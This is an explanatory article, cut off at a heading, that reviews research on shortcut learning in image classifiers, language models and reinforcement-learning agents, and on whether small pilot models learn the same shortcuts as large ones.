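# Whether small or briefly trained models learn the same shortcut features as large models

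## What would it mean for a small and a large model to learn the same shortcut?

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers on the training data are mostly right or, for an agent that acts in an environment, until its actions earn a high reward. Usually several rules would achieve this, and nothing in the data identifies the one the designers intended. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning and have documented it in image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents.

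A team planning an expensive training run might train a small model first, look for its shortcuts and change the data to remove them. That only helps if the large model would have learned the same shortcuts, so "the same" needs a clear definition.

### Birds on water and a coin at the end of the level

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fail on data that differ systematically. Their smallest demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network easily classified new pictures with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the answer. It had learned to use the objects' location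 and ignore their shape. Testing it on more pictures of the original kind could not have revealed this, because classifying those pictures by location gives the same answers as classifying them by shape.

Location is the shortcut feature here (many papers say "spurious feature") because it predicts the label in training but not under the conditions that matter later. Shape is the core feature, the one the designers want the model to use.

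A more realistic case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary image network trained on this set averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background, out of four, where it did worst.

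The best-known example with an agent comes from CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right end next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

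In an agent, a shortcut like this acts as a proxy goal, which the agent pursues in place of the intended goal because the two coincided in training. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into some coins on its way, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%.

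Even in this simple game, the agent's behaviour at first fit two proxies, "move right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got there, which suggests it had learned "move right". The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward during training to guide the component that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, which fits "go to the wall" instead. The two components learned different proxies even though they shared most of their image processing and trained on the same levels. This shows that the training levels alone do not determine the proxy, but it is not direct evidence about model size, because the two components had different functions.

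### The pilot and what it assumes

Suppose a team wants to train a large CoinRun agent and trains a small one first. The small run is the pilot run, and the large run it is meant to predict is the full-scale run. The team tests the small agent on levels where features that always appeared together in training no longer do, and the agent runs past the coin. The team then randomises the coin's position in the training levels, so that "move right" no longer earns the full reward, and trains the large agent on those levels.

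The repair step can work, but the result depends on how much the training data varies. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the top right, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

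*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why an agent may still learn to pursue a proxy when a small share of training levels penalize it. Rewards are scaled so that an agent's total return in a level lies between 0 and 1. α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's reward, and ε is how far below the best possible average return training may stop. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average, so if α ≤ ε, it counts as good enough and training may settle on it. The theorem establishes only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which rules the network learns most readily. A longer run might also get closer to the optimum, which means a smaller ε, so a pilot and the full-scale run may need different values of α.

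All of this assumes that the pilot reveals every shortcut the full-scale run would learn. The pilot may also have extra shortcuts that the large model would never learn, but these only lead the team to randomise something needlessly. The real danger is that the pilot misses a shortcut the large model would learn, so the team doesn't randomise it.

There are general reasons to doubt that a small and a large model will learn the same shortcut. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that when two settings of a network's parameters do equally well on the training data, which one the network ends up with depends on random effects, such as the parameters' starting values, and on the model's inductive biases, meaning the preferences built into its design and training method. Size may well affect those preferences. Models of similar size can also differ in the shortcuts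 they use. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained two language models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. On the same data, they confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate shortcuts and RoBERTa on six.

Another complication is that the full-scale model trains on repaired data rather than the pilot's original data. The repair removes the easiest shortcut, but the model may learn the next easiest one instead. A careful team would run the pilot again after each repair.

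### Small in what respect?

A pilot model can have fewer parameters, see less data or train for fewer steps. In practice, a team on a budget cuts all three together, but each cut may affect shortcut learning differently.

A network large enough to fit every training example, which researchers call overparameterised, can rely on the background for most Waterbirds images and memorise the exceptions. A small network has too few parameters to do this. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use this difference to explain why larger models did worse on the rare groups when training gave those groups extra weight.

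Cutting the training data removes examples that contradict a shortcut. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set would contain five or six waterbirds on land, hardly enough to teach a network that the background is an unreliable cue. Shortening an agent's training episodes can have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chased them and shields gave protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in 200-step tests it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. A pilot run with 25-step episodes would therefore have shown a preference for shields that training on longer episodes did not produce.

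Stopping early also matters, as results on Waterbirds show. The network with 60.0% accuracy on its worst group had trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the data. After one epoch, the same kind of network had 93.8% average accuracy but only 6.7% on the worst group. Both networks had the background shortcut, but to very different degrees, and a team that looked only at average accuracy would mistake the short run for a decent stand-in for the long one.

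### Encoded and used

Two models can also encode the same feature but do different things with it. A network encodes a feature if one can read the feature from its internal activity, typically by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on that activity. It uses the feature if changing the feature changes its output.

A network can encode a feature well and still make little use of it in its predictions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird always matched. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, so it could recognise the birds, but the background had outweighed them in its predictions. In a harder test, they joined two images, with an easy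 digit on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the core feature. Some networks got 0% on the worst group, yet a probe recovered the core feature from their activity with high accuracy. The probe failed only where the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training and the core feature was much more complex than the digit.

Agents show the same split. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking agents, which often headed for the top-right corner when the cheese lay elsewhere. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The agent used these channels, since setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. But it went to the cheese only some of the time, and distances in the maze, such as how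 far away the cheese was, helped predict whether it would. So whether even one model has learned the shortcut can depend on the maze.

A pilot experiment on a small model needs to predict which features the large model will use. Finding the same features inside both networks does not show that the large one uses them.

### Four outcomes at full scale

If the pilot reveals one shortcut and the team randomises only that factor, the effect on the full-scale model depends on which shortcuts it would have learned from the original data.

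- It would have learned the same shortcut at a similar strength. The team has repaired the right thing, provided the dose was large enough.
- It would have learned the same shortcut but relied on it less. The repair does no harm, though some of the effort was unnecessary and the pilot made the problem look worse than it was.
- It would have learned a different shortcut in its place. The team has randomised a factor that the large model would have ignored, and the shortcut that it would have followed is still in the data.
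- It would have learned the same shortcut plus others. The repair removes one of them, and the large model is free to lean on the rest.

A shortcut that only the large model learns is also hard to notice afterwards. Suppose a large CoinRun agent learned to follow a faint detail of the scenery that tends to appear near the coin, and the small agent could not detect that detail. The team would test the large agent by moving the coin, because it knows agents can fail when the coin moves. If the scenery moved with the coin, the large agent would pass while still relying on the shortcut.

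Whether two models have learned the same shortcut also depends on how precisely the shortcut is described. An agent that runs right and an agent that runs to a wall on the right behave identically until they can pass through the wall. It seems safest to call two models' shortcuts the same only if the models respond alike on tests that separate the shortcut from the core feature and from similar shortcuts.

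### Measuring how much a model relies on a shortcut

Average accuracy is a poor guide, as these invented figures for two bird classifiers show.

| Group | Share of test images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 99% | 96% |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | 99% | 96% |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | 40% | 94% |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 30% | 90% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **95.8%** | **95.8%** |

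Model A goes mostly by the background and model B mostly by the bird, but the misleading images are too rare to change the average error much. Worst-group error shows the difference. It is the highest error rate in any group when the test images are divided by label and shortcut, and here it is 70% for model A and 10% for model B. To compute it, someone has to name the shortcut beforehand and label the images for it. A high worst-group error can also have other causes, since a rare group may simply contain harder images.

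A cue-conflict test uses only inputs on which the shortcut and the core feature point to different answers, and records which one the model follows. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks classify a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. The standard score for shape against texture is called shape bias. CoinRun with the coin moved is a cue-conflict test for an agent. Langosco and colleagues ran another, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had gone by colour.

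Researchers can also insert a cue into an input, or take it out, and record how the output changes. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, did this with a skin cancer classifier. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 46% of the benign training and test images and in none of the malignant ones. They pasted patches into 361 malignant test images and computed the average size of the change in predicted probability:

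(1/n) × Σ |P(malignant | image with patch) − P(malignant | original image)|

They also counted how often the diagnosis flipped, because an average of absolute changes does not show their direction. The patches led to significantly more misdiagnoses. Editing an image can itself change a network's output, so they checked that filling in random spots on patch-free images had little effect.

The same idea applies to text. In the sentence-pair data that Ravuru and Srivastava used, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86), but a given model may or may not exploit that association. They first tested whether the model still favoured a cue's usual label on examples where the cue was present but that label was wrong. Then they had a language model rewrite examples without the cue while keeping the meaning, and measured how far the classifier's probability for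 the label fell.

Comparing models of different sizes adds another difficulty, because small models make more mistakes of every kind. Suppose a small classifier errs on 25% of images where bird and background agree and 30% where they conflict, while a large one errs on 2% and 20%. When bird and background conflict, the large model's error rises by 18 percentage points and the small model's by only five, even though the large model has the lower worst-group error. A team that compared only worst-group errors would wrongly conclude that the large model relied less on the shortcut.

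## Why would training favour some features over others, and does model size matter?

Networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from random parameters and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error on some training examples. When two features both predict the label, the network initially learns more of the one that reduces the error faster in the early steps. Once that feature accounts for most of the labels, little error remains to drive learning of the other. A pilot run on a small network can therefore find the shortcuts a large network would learn only if the same features are favoured early in training in both.

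### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to arrive at simple rules when more complex ones would fit the data just as well. Many researchers see it as a reason why networks do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make networks ignore better features. The paper's example is a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. Colour is a simple feature that works except on polar bears. Shape is almost always right, but using it takes a more complex rule.

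They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, because one class has high values and the other has low values. They also built features in which the two classes alternate in bands, and a feature with five bands needs four pieces. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removed its information about the label.

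In one test, the data contained one linear feature and 249 banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all 249 banded features did not change how well the network separated the classes, while shuffling the linear one reduced its performance to chance. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks reached 100% accuracy using the banded ones, so those features were not too hard to learn.

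Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less predictive. In another dataset the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while every banded feature could give 100%. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained six networks on it, with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 neurons. All six scored 94% to 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. The smallest network's results would therefore have been a good guide to the largest's, though a threefold difference in width is tiny by the standards of real training runs.

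They found the same with images. Each image joined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task and reports that networks respond to the photograph if one keeps only the top-ranked components of what they have learned. As on Waterbirds, the networks seem to encode a feature they do not use.

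### Predictive and available

Counting pieces does not explain why a network relies on the background rather than the bird, since neither is a simple feature of the pixels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which feature a network uses. They are predictivity, the probability that the feature alone gives the right label, and availability, how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

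They varied the two independently. Each artificial example began as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature, which they multiplied by separate factors and mixed into a list of 100 numbers. A larger factor made a feature more available without making it more predictive. Since the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut a little, so they defined shortcut bias as the difference:

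shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut

When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one, and with a large enough difference in availability they did so even when it was less predictive. Networks showed a clear shortcut bias when the shortcut's availability factor was 64 times larger than the core feature's, even though the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%. This bias grew with the number of layers.

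The theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer. Availability has no effect if the neurons are linear. If they are ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ. Here a is the feature's availability factor, and μ measures how far apart the two classes lie on that feature. For a predictivity of 90%, μ is 1.28, and for 85% it is 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its factor is about 1.24 times the other's. The proof replaces the ReLU network with an approximation and assumes tightly clustered data, so this number is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a modest advantage in availability can outweigh a disadvantage in predictivity.

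In images, a feature can be more available just because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was four times as large, the network relied on the circle even when the square was more predictive. On a version of the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird, cutting away patches of background or turning the background grey all made the network rely more on the bird.

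These properties depend mostly on the data. A background covers the same share of the image whether the network has a million parameters or a billion, and a linear feature stays linear. This is the basic reason to expect small and large models to start with the same shortcuts. But availability also depends on the network. Depth increased the bias, so a deep model may follow a shortcut more strongly than a shallow pilot does. Networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also responded differently to changes in the background, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that this earlier training had changed which features were available. A pilot that starts from random parameters may therefore be a poor guide to a full-scale run that starts from a pretrained network.

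### Early training depends little on width

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives more direct evidence by studying how networks change in their first training steps. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel splits what a network can learn into patterns, each with an eigenvalue, and networks learn patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. For linear networks, the paper showed that when most training examples share a shortcut, the shortcut has a larger eigenvalue and still strongly influences the output after training. Experiments with a ReLU network and ResNet-18 were consistent with this result. The networks learn the shortcut faster here because the data are imbalanced, and a pilot and a full-scale run would share that imbalance.

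*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) gives another reason. If a network with one hidden layer starts with small weights, its early training approximately follows a function that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. Adding neurons at this stage therefore adds more copies of the same search for the same features.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared networks of different widths on realistic tasks. Early in training, sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same loss and gave nearly the same outputs on individual test examples. On five million small images, networks with a width of just 128 stayed close to the wider ones for a full pass through the data. Staying close required a width of about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000 on a collection of Wikipedia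 text. Narrower networks matched the wider ones for a while and then fell behind, the narrowest soonest.

This agreement depends on a particular method, the maximal update parameterisation, for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a network's width. It did not appear under the other methods that Vyas and colleagues tried, and it weakened when networks went through the same data many times. The test examples were also of the same kind as the training data, so two networks could agree on them and still differ on a cue-conflict test. The experiments make it likely that small and large models start alike, but they did not test shortcuts directly.

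### A linear shortcut against an XOR core feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse mathematically how a shortcut and a core feature compete over a whole training run. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, called exclusive or (XOR), is the core feature. It is harder to learn than it looks because neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share q of examples. All other numbers are random noise.

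The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and both its layers train on a fresh batch of examples at every step. The theorem assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate and large batches. The exceptions must also be very rare: q has to be much smaller than 1/log d, so it shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. The number of neurons can be anything between roughly log⁵ d and d^C, where C is a large constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), after on the order of log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the network has

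- an accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) on inputs where the shortcut matches the label, and
- an accuracy of at most d^(−C) on inputs where it does not.

For long inputs, then, the network is almost always right when the shortcut works and almost always wrong when the shortcut fails. Without the shortcut, a network of this kind would learn XOR with roughly this much training.

In the proof, training pushes every neuron directly towards the shortcut, the third number, because that number alone predicts the label. The push towards XOR depends on how strongly the neuron already responds to XOR, and at first it barely responds. Both responses grow geometrically, but the response to the shortcut starts out larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the length of the input. Soon the network classifies nearly all examples correctly and with high confidence. The training loss gives little weight to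 such examples, so the signal that could have taught the network XOR shrinks exponentially as the response to the shortcut grows. The examples where the shortcut fails still produce large errors, but there are too few of them to have much effect.

The conclusion is the same for every width in the permitted range. At d = 100, log⁵ d is about 2,000, but simulated networks with only ten neurons went through the same phases. For this kind of data, a pilot run with a narrow network would correctly predict the shortcut that a much wider one learns. However, the theorem covers only one hidden layer and one shortcut, and does not address the effect of adding depth.

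### When the shortcut has exceptions

If q stays fixed as the inputs get longer, the examples that contradict the shortcut eventually affect training. The shortcut grows until these examples influence the network as strongly as those that support it. It can then overshoot and shrink, which makes it suppress the learning of XOR less. In simulations with large enough q, several neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500. The network split into two groups of neurons, one for XOR and one for the shortcut, and it never fully lost the shortcut.

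LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a whole network, but they calculated when XOR overtakes the shortcut in an idealised single neuron. If w₀ is the initial strength of the XOR feature and g = log((1 − q)/q), the crossing comes at

time ≈ log(√g / w₀) / (2q(1 − q)g),

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, counted from when the shortcut has reached its full strength. With w₀ = 0.01, the crossing comes at about 13 if 10% of examples are exceptions, and at about 59 if 1% are. In the second case, a pilot that stopped at 30 would show a network that follows the shortcut, while a full-scale run of 100 would have learned XOR. The pilot would find a real shortcut but exaggerate how much the finished model relies on it.

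Cutting the amount of data can have a similar effect. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as describing the training labels as briefly as possible, using a rule plus corrections for the examples it gets wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of examples, while the core feature takes 10,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the shortcut gives the shorter description up to about 34,600 examples, and the core feature does beyond that. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

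By the same reasoning, a learner with enough data can also learn complex cues in the environment that are just as unreliable as the simple ones. A full-scale run might then drop the pilot's shortcut and pick up another that the pilot had too little data to learn.

### Which features fit into a small model

So far, the competing features have all predicted the same label. A large language model learns thousands of tasks at once, and they compete for space inside it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, begin with the usual formula for how a model's loss, its average error, falls with its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

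loss = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b

More data reduces only the last term. Even with unlimited data, a small model keeps the penalty A/N^a, and a much larger model can reach a lower loss with limited data. The large model must therefore be able to learn some part of the training data that the small one can't.

To find out which part, they analysed a network that learns a mixture of tasks. Task k makes up a share π of the training examples, and its answers depend on several features of the input. Each feature has a variance λ, which measures how much of the task's answers it accounts for. An encoder of width N compresses the input into N numbers that all tasks share, and each task has its own decoder that computes its answer from them. Different tasks have orthogonal features, so no two tasks need the same ones.

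In this setting, keeping a feature lowers the average loss by exactly u = πλ, which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. The encoder has room for N features, so the loss is lowest when it keeps the N with the highest utility.

Take a common task that makes up 95% of training and a rare one that makes up 5%. Each has five features, with variances 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The seven highest utilities are:

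| Rank | Feature | Frequency × variance | Utility |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first feature | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |
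| 7 | Rare task, second feature | 0.05 × 1/4 | 0.013 |

A model of width 4 learns four features of the common task and nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. This is hard to see from its average loss, because those four features remove 92% of the total loss. A model of width 5 also learns the rare task's most important feature. The width-4 model learns that feature too if the rare task is made slightly more common, because at 6% of training the feature moves up to fourth place.

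Complex tasks are at a disadvantage, as rare ones are, because they spread their variance over many features, each of which then has a low utility. In simulations with 32 tasks, the losses of networks of different widths closely matched the predictions. When Huang and colleagues made some tasks more complex than others, frequency alone no longer predicted what a network would learn, but utility still did. Training ten times longer, for a million steps, did not help a network learn the tasks that its width had excluded, although a small network could have learned any one of these tasks in isolation.

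### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The theorem describes the best solution for each width. Huang and colleagues also explain why gradient descent has trouble keeping a rare feature in a small model. Common tasks change the encoder only while errors remain on them. If δ is the part of the common tasks that the encoder does not yet capture, and m is the highest utility among their features, their combined gradient is at most 2√(mδ) in size. A wide model can make δ very small, and the common tasks then stop changing the rest of the network. In a narrow model δ stays large, and the common tasks keep changing every neuron. A rare feature can remain only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature the model has kept.

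The simplest case is one neuron trained on two tasks, one common and one rare. Each example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards that task's feature, and each example of the common task turns it part of the way back. After G steps on the common task, only about e^(−2ηG) of the turn remains, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and 100 steps between rare examples, about 14% remains.

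They tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting all its missed examples in one batch, so that its overall frequency did not change. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving across batches.

### Language models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues tested whether real language models behave this way by training OLMo models, whose training code is openly available, at five sizes from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The training data contained up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text, with artificial tasks mixed in. For these tasks, the researchers assigned hidden values from 0 to 99 to 100 random tokens. In the comparison task, the model was given two of these tokens and had to predict a third that indicated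 whether the first value was lower. In the addition task, it had to predict the token whose value was the sum of the two, starting again from 0 after 99. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so the researchers could tell whether a model had learned the hidden values or only memorised pairs.

Larger models learned tasks that appeared much less often in training. When each batch contained between ten and 100 examples of the comparison task, models of all sizes were about equally good at it for a given level of general language ability. With one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and each stopped improving at a different level. On the addition task, only larger models that saw frequent examples could handle new pairs.

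The gradients also fitted the interference account. Among the neurons most involved in the comparison task, updates from ordinary text in the 20-million-parameter model often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the task. The similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero.

These results are good evidence that small models miss rare tasks under a normal training budget, but weaker evidence that small language models could never learn them. The million-step test used only the simple networks, and no language model was trained far longer than usual for its size. Huang and colleagues also present interference as one explanation alongside others, such as larger models learning more from each example.

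### Would a small model's shortcuts be a subset of a large one's?

In the theorem, the same ranking of features applies to models of every width, and a wider model learns more features from it, including everything a narrower model learns. If shortcuts followed this rule, the full-scale model would learn every shortcut that a small pilot model learned, but the pilot would miss shortcuts that are rare or complex.

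A small CoinRun agent might fail to learn a cue because it is rare, even if it is easy to see. Suppose 1% of levels took place in caves where the coin always lay under a lamp. "Move right" would work in every level, so a small agent would learn it, but perhaps only a large agent would learn to look for the lamp.

This is an inference, because the theorem concerns separate tasks with orthogonal features, and the network is given each example's task. But a background and a bird are two cues for the same label, so the value of learning one depends on what the network has already learned from the other. If the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, recognising the bird helps mainly with the remaining 5%. A large model that has learned both might use mostly the bird, in which case the small model's features would still be a subset of those the large model encodes, but not of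 those it uses.

The experiments of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues contradict a simple version of the subset idea. Their networks had more than enough capacity to learn the banded features, and relying on the linear feature misclassified 5% of test examples, yet tripling the width did not lead any network to use the better features. This is probably because the networks had memorised most of the exceptions in the training data, where their accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, every batch was new, so memorising did not help, and networks learned the core feature when exceptions were common enough. The subset idea therefore seems more plausible for models that see most of their data once, as many language models do, than for those that go through a small dataset many times.

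Huang and colleagues' results also suggest a way to make pilots more informative. A small model can often learn a rare task when it is no longer rare, so a team could train extra pilots on data in which unusual situations, such as the cave levels, are much more frequent. The team would need to know which situations to make more frequent, and the extra pilots would not reveal a shortcut too complex for the small model to learn at any frequency.

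## Does a larger model rely more or less on a known shortcut?

Once a team knows of a shortcut, it can train models of several sizes on the same data and compare their worst-group errors. Two studies that did this reached apparently conflicting results, and most of the difference is explained by how they trained their models. Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who studied overparameterisation, found that larger models made far more mistakes where the shortcut misleads. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger models did no worse and sometimes did better.

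### Wider models and upweighted groups

Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. The CelebA task was to tell whether a person has blond hair. Gender was the shortcut, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples, so a group this small has little influence. Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare groups more weight by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups had the same total weight. A photograph of a blond man then counted about 52 times as much as one of a woman who isn't blond.

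For CelebA they trained an image network, ResNet-10, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its output. They also made an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, in which the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time. These were the worst-group errors on test data:

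| Training method and model | CelebA | Waterbirds | Artificial data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Upweighting, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Upweighting, models that fit every training example | over 60% | 42.4% at best | about 55% |
| Ordinary training, all sizes | over 50% | about 44% | over 48% |

The best small models did not fit all their training data. The CelebA network of width 1 got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training, and the best Waterbirds model, with 90 random combinations, got 17.7% wrong. The largest models made no training errors, yet misclassified most of the blond men in the test set. Their average test error was still lower than the small models'.

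In the artificial data, each example had 100 numbers that depended on the label and 100 that depended on the shortcut. Every number was +1 or −1 plus random noise, and the noise had a variance of 100 in the first group and 1 in the second. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse, which is good evidence that the shortcut had caused the problem.

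### How memorising can favour the shortcut

A small model that followed the shortcut would make large errors on the two rare groups. With upweighting, those groups carry half the total weight, so training pushes the model towards the core feature. A large model can fit the data perfectly either by following the shortcut and memorising the exceptions from random details of each image, or by following the core feature and memorising the examples that feature gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training favours the solution that takes less memorising.

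In the artificial data, a model that follows the shortcut has to memorise the 300 exceptions. A model that follows the core feature can average that feature's 100 numbers, but noise still gives the average the wrong sign in about 16% of cases, which leaves about 480 examples to memorise. By this rough count, following the shortcut requires less memorisation. If half of the examples were exceptions, it would require memorising 1,500 of them, far more than following the core feature would.

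The simulation results were consistent with this. With balanced groups, overparameterised models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. Larger models also did no worse when the shortcut was noisier than the core feature. They did worse only when exceptions to the shortcut were rare and the shortcut was a clear enough signal.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of the argument for a linear classifier whose inputs include many extra noise numbers. Among all the weights that fit the training data, training converges to the smallest, measured by the sum of their squares. To memorise an example, the classifier puts weight on that example's own noise pattern. With enough noise numbers the patterns barely overlap, so memorising one example hardly affects the others, and each one adds a similar amount to the total:

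- following the shortcut: total ≤ a constant + another constant × number of exceptions
- following the core feature: total ≥ a constant × number of all training examples

When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut solution has the smaller total. The theorem requires an almost noiseless shortcut and at most one exception in 2,001 examples, conditions far more extreme than those in Waterbirds. Under those conditions, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 when there are enough noise numbers, compared with below 1/4 in a comparable case with none.

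The theory also explains why upweighting rare groups stops working. Once a linear classifier can fit every example, training converges to the max-margin classifier whether or not those groups have extra weight. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, and the max-margin classifier makes the smallest margin as large as possible for classifier weights of a given size.

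### Removing examples instead of reweighting them

Subsampling, which randomly discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, did help large models. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small upweighted network, and almost the same average error. After subsampling, larger models also had lower average and worst-group error than smaller ones.

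This fits the memorisation account. If common examples are discarded, a model following the core feature would have fewer examples to memorise, while upweighting doesn't change that number.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried a strong penalty on large weights, which kept even the large models from fitting every training example. Combined with upweighting, the penalty lowered the large models' worst-group error on all three datasets. Larger models then did better than small ones on Waterbirds, but a small model still did best on CelebA and the artificial data. A model's capacity to memorise seems to matter more here than its number of parameters, but size still had some effect with the penalty.

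### Ordinary training at many sizes

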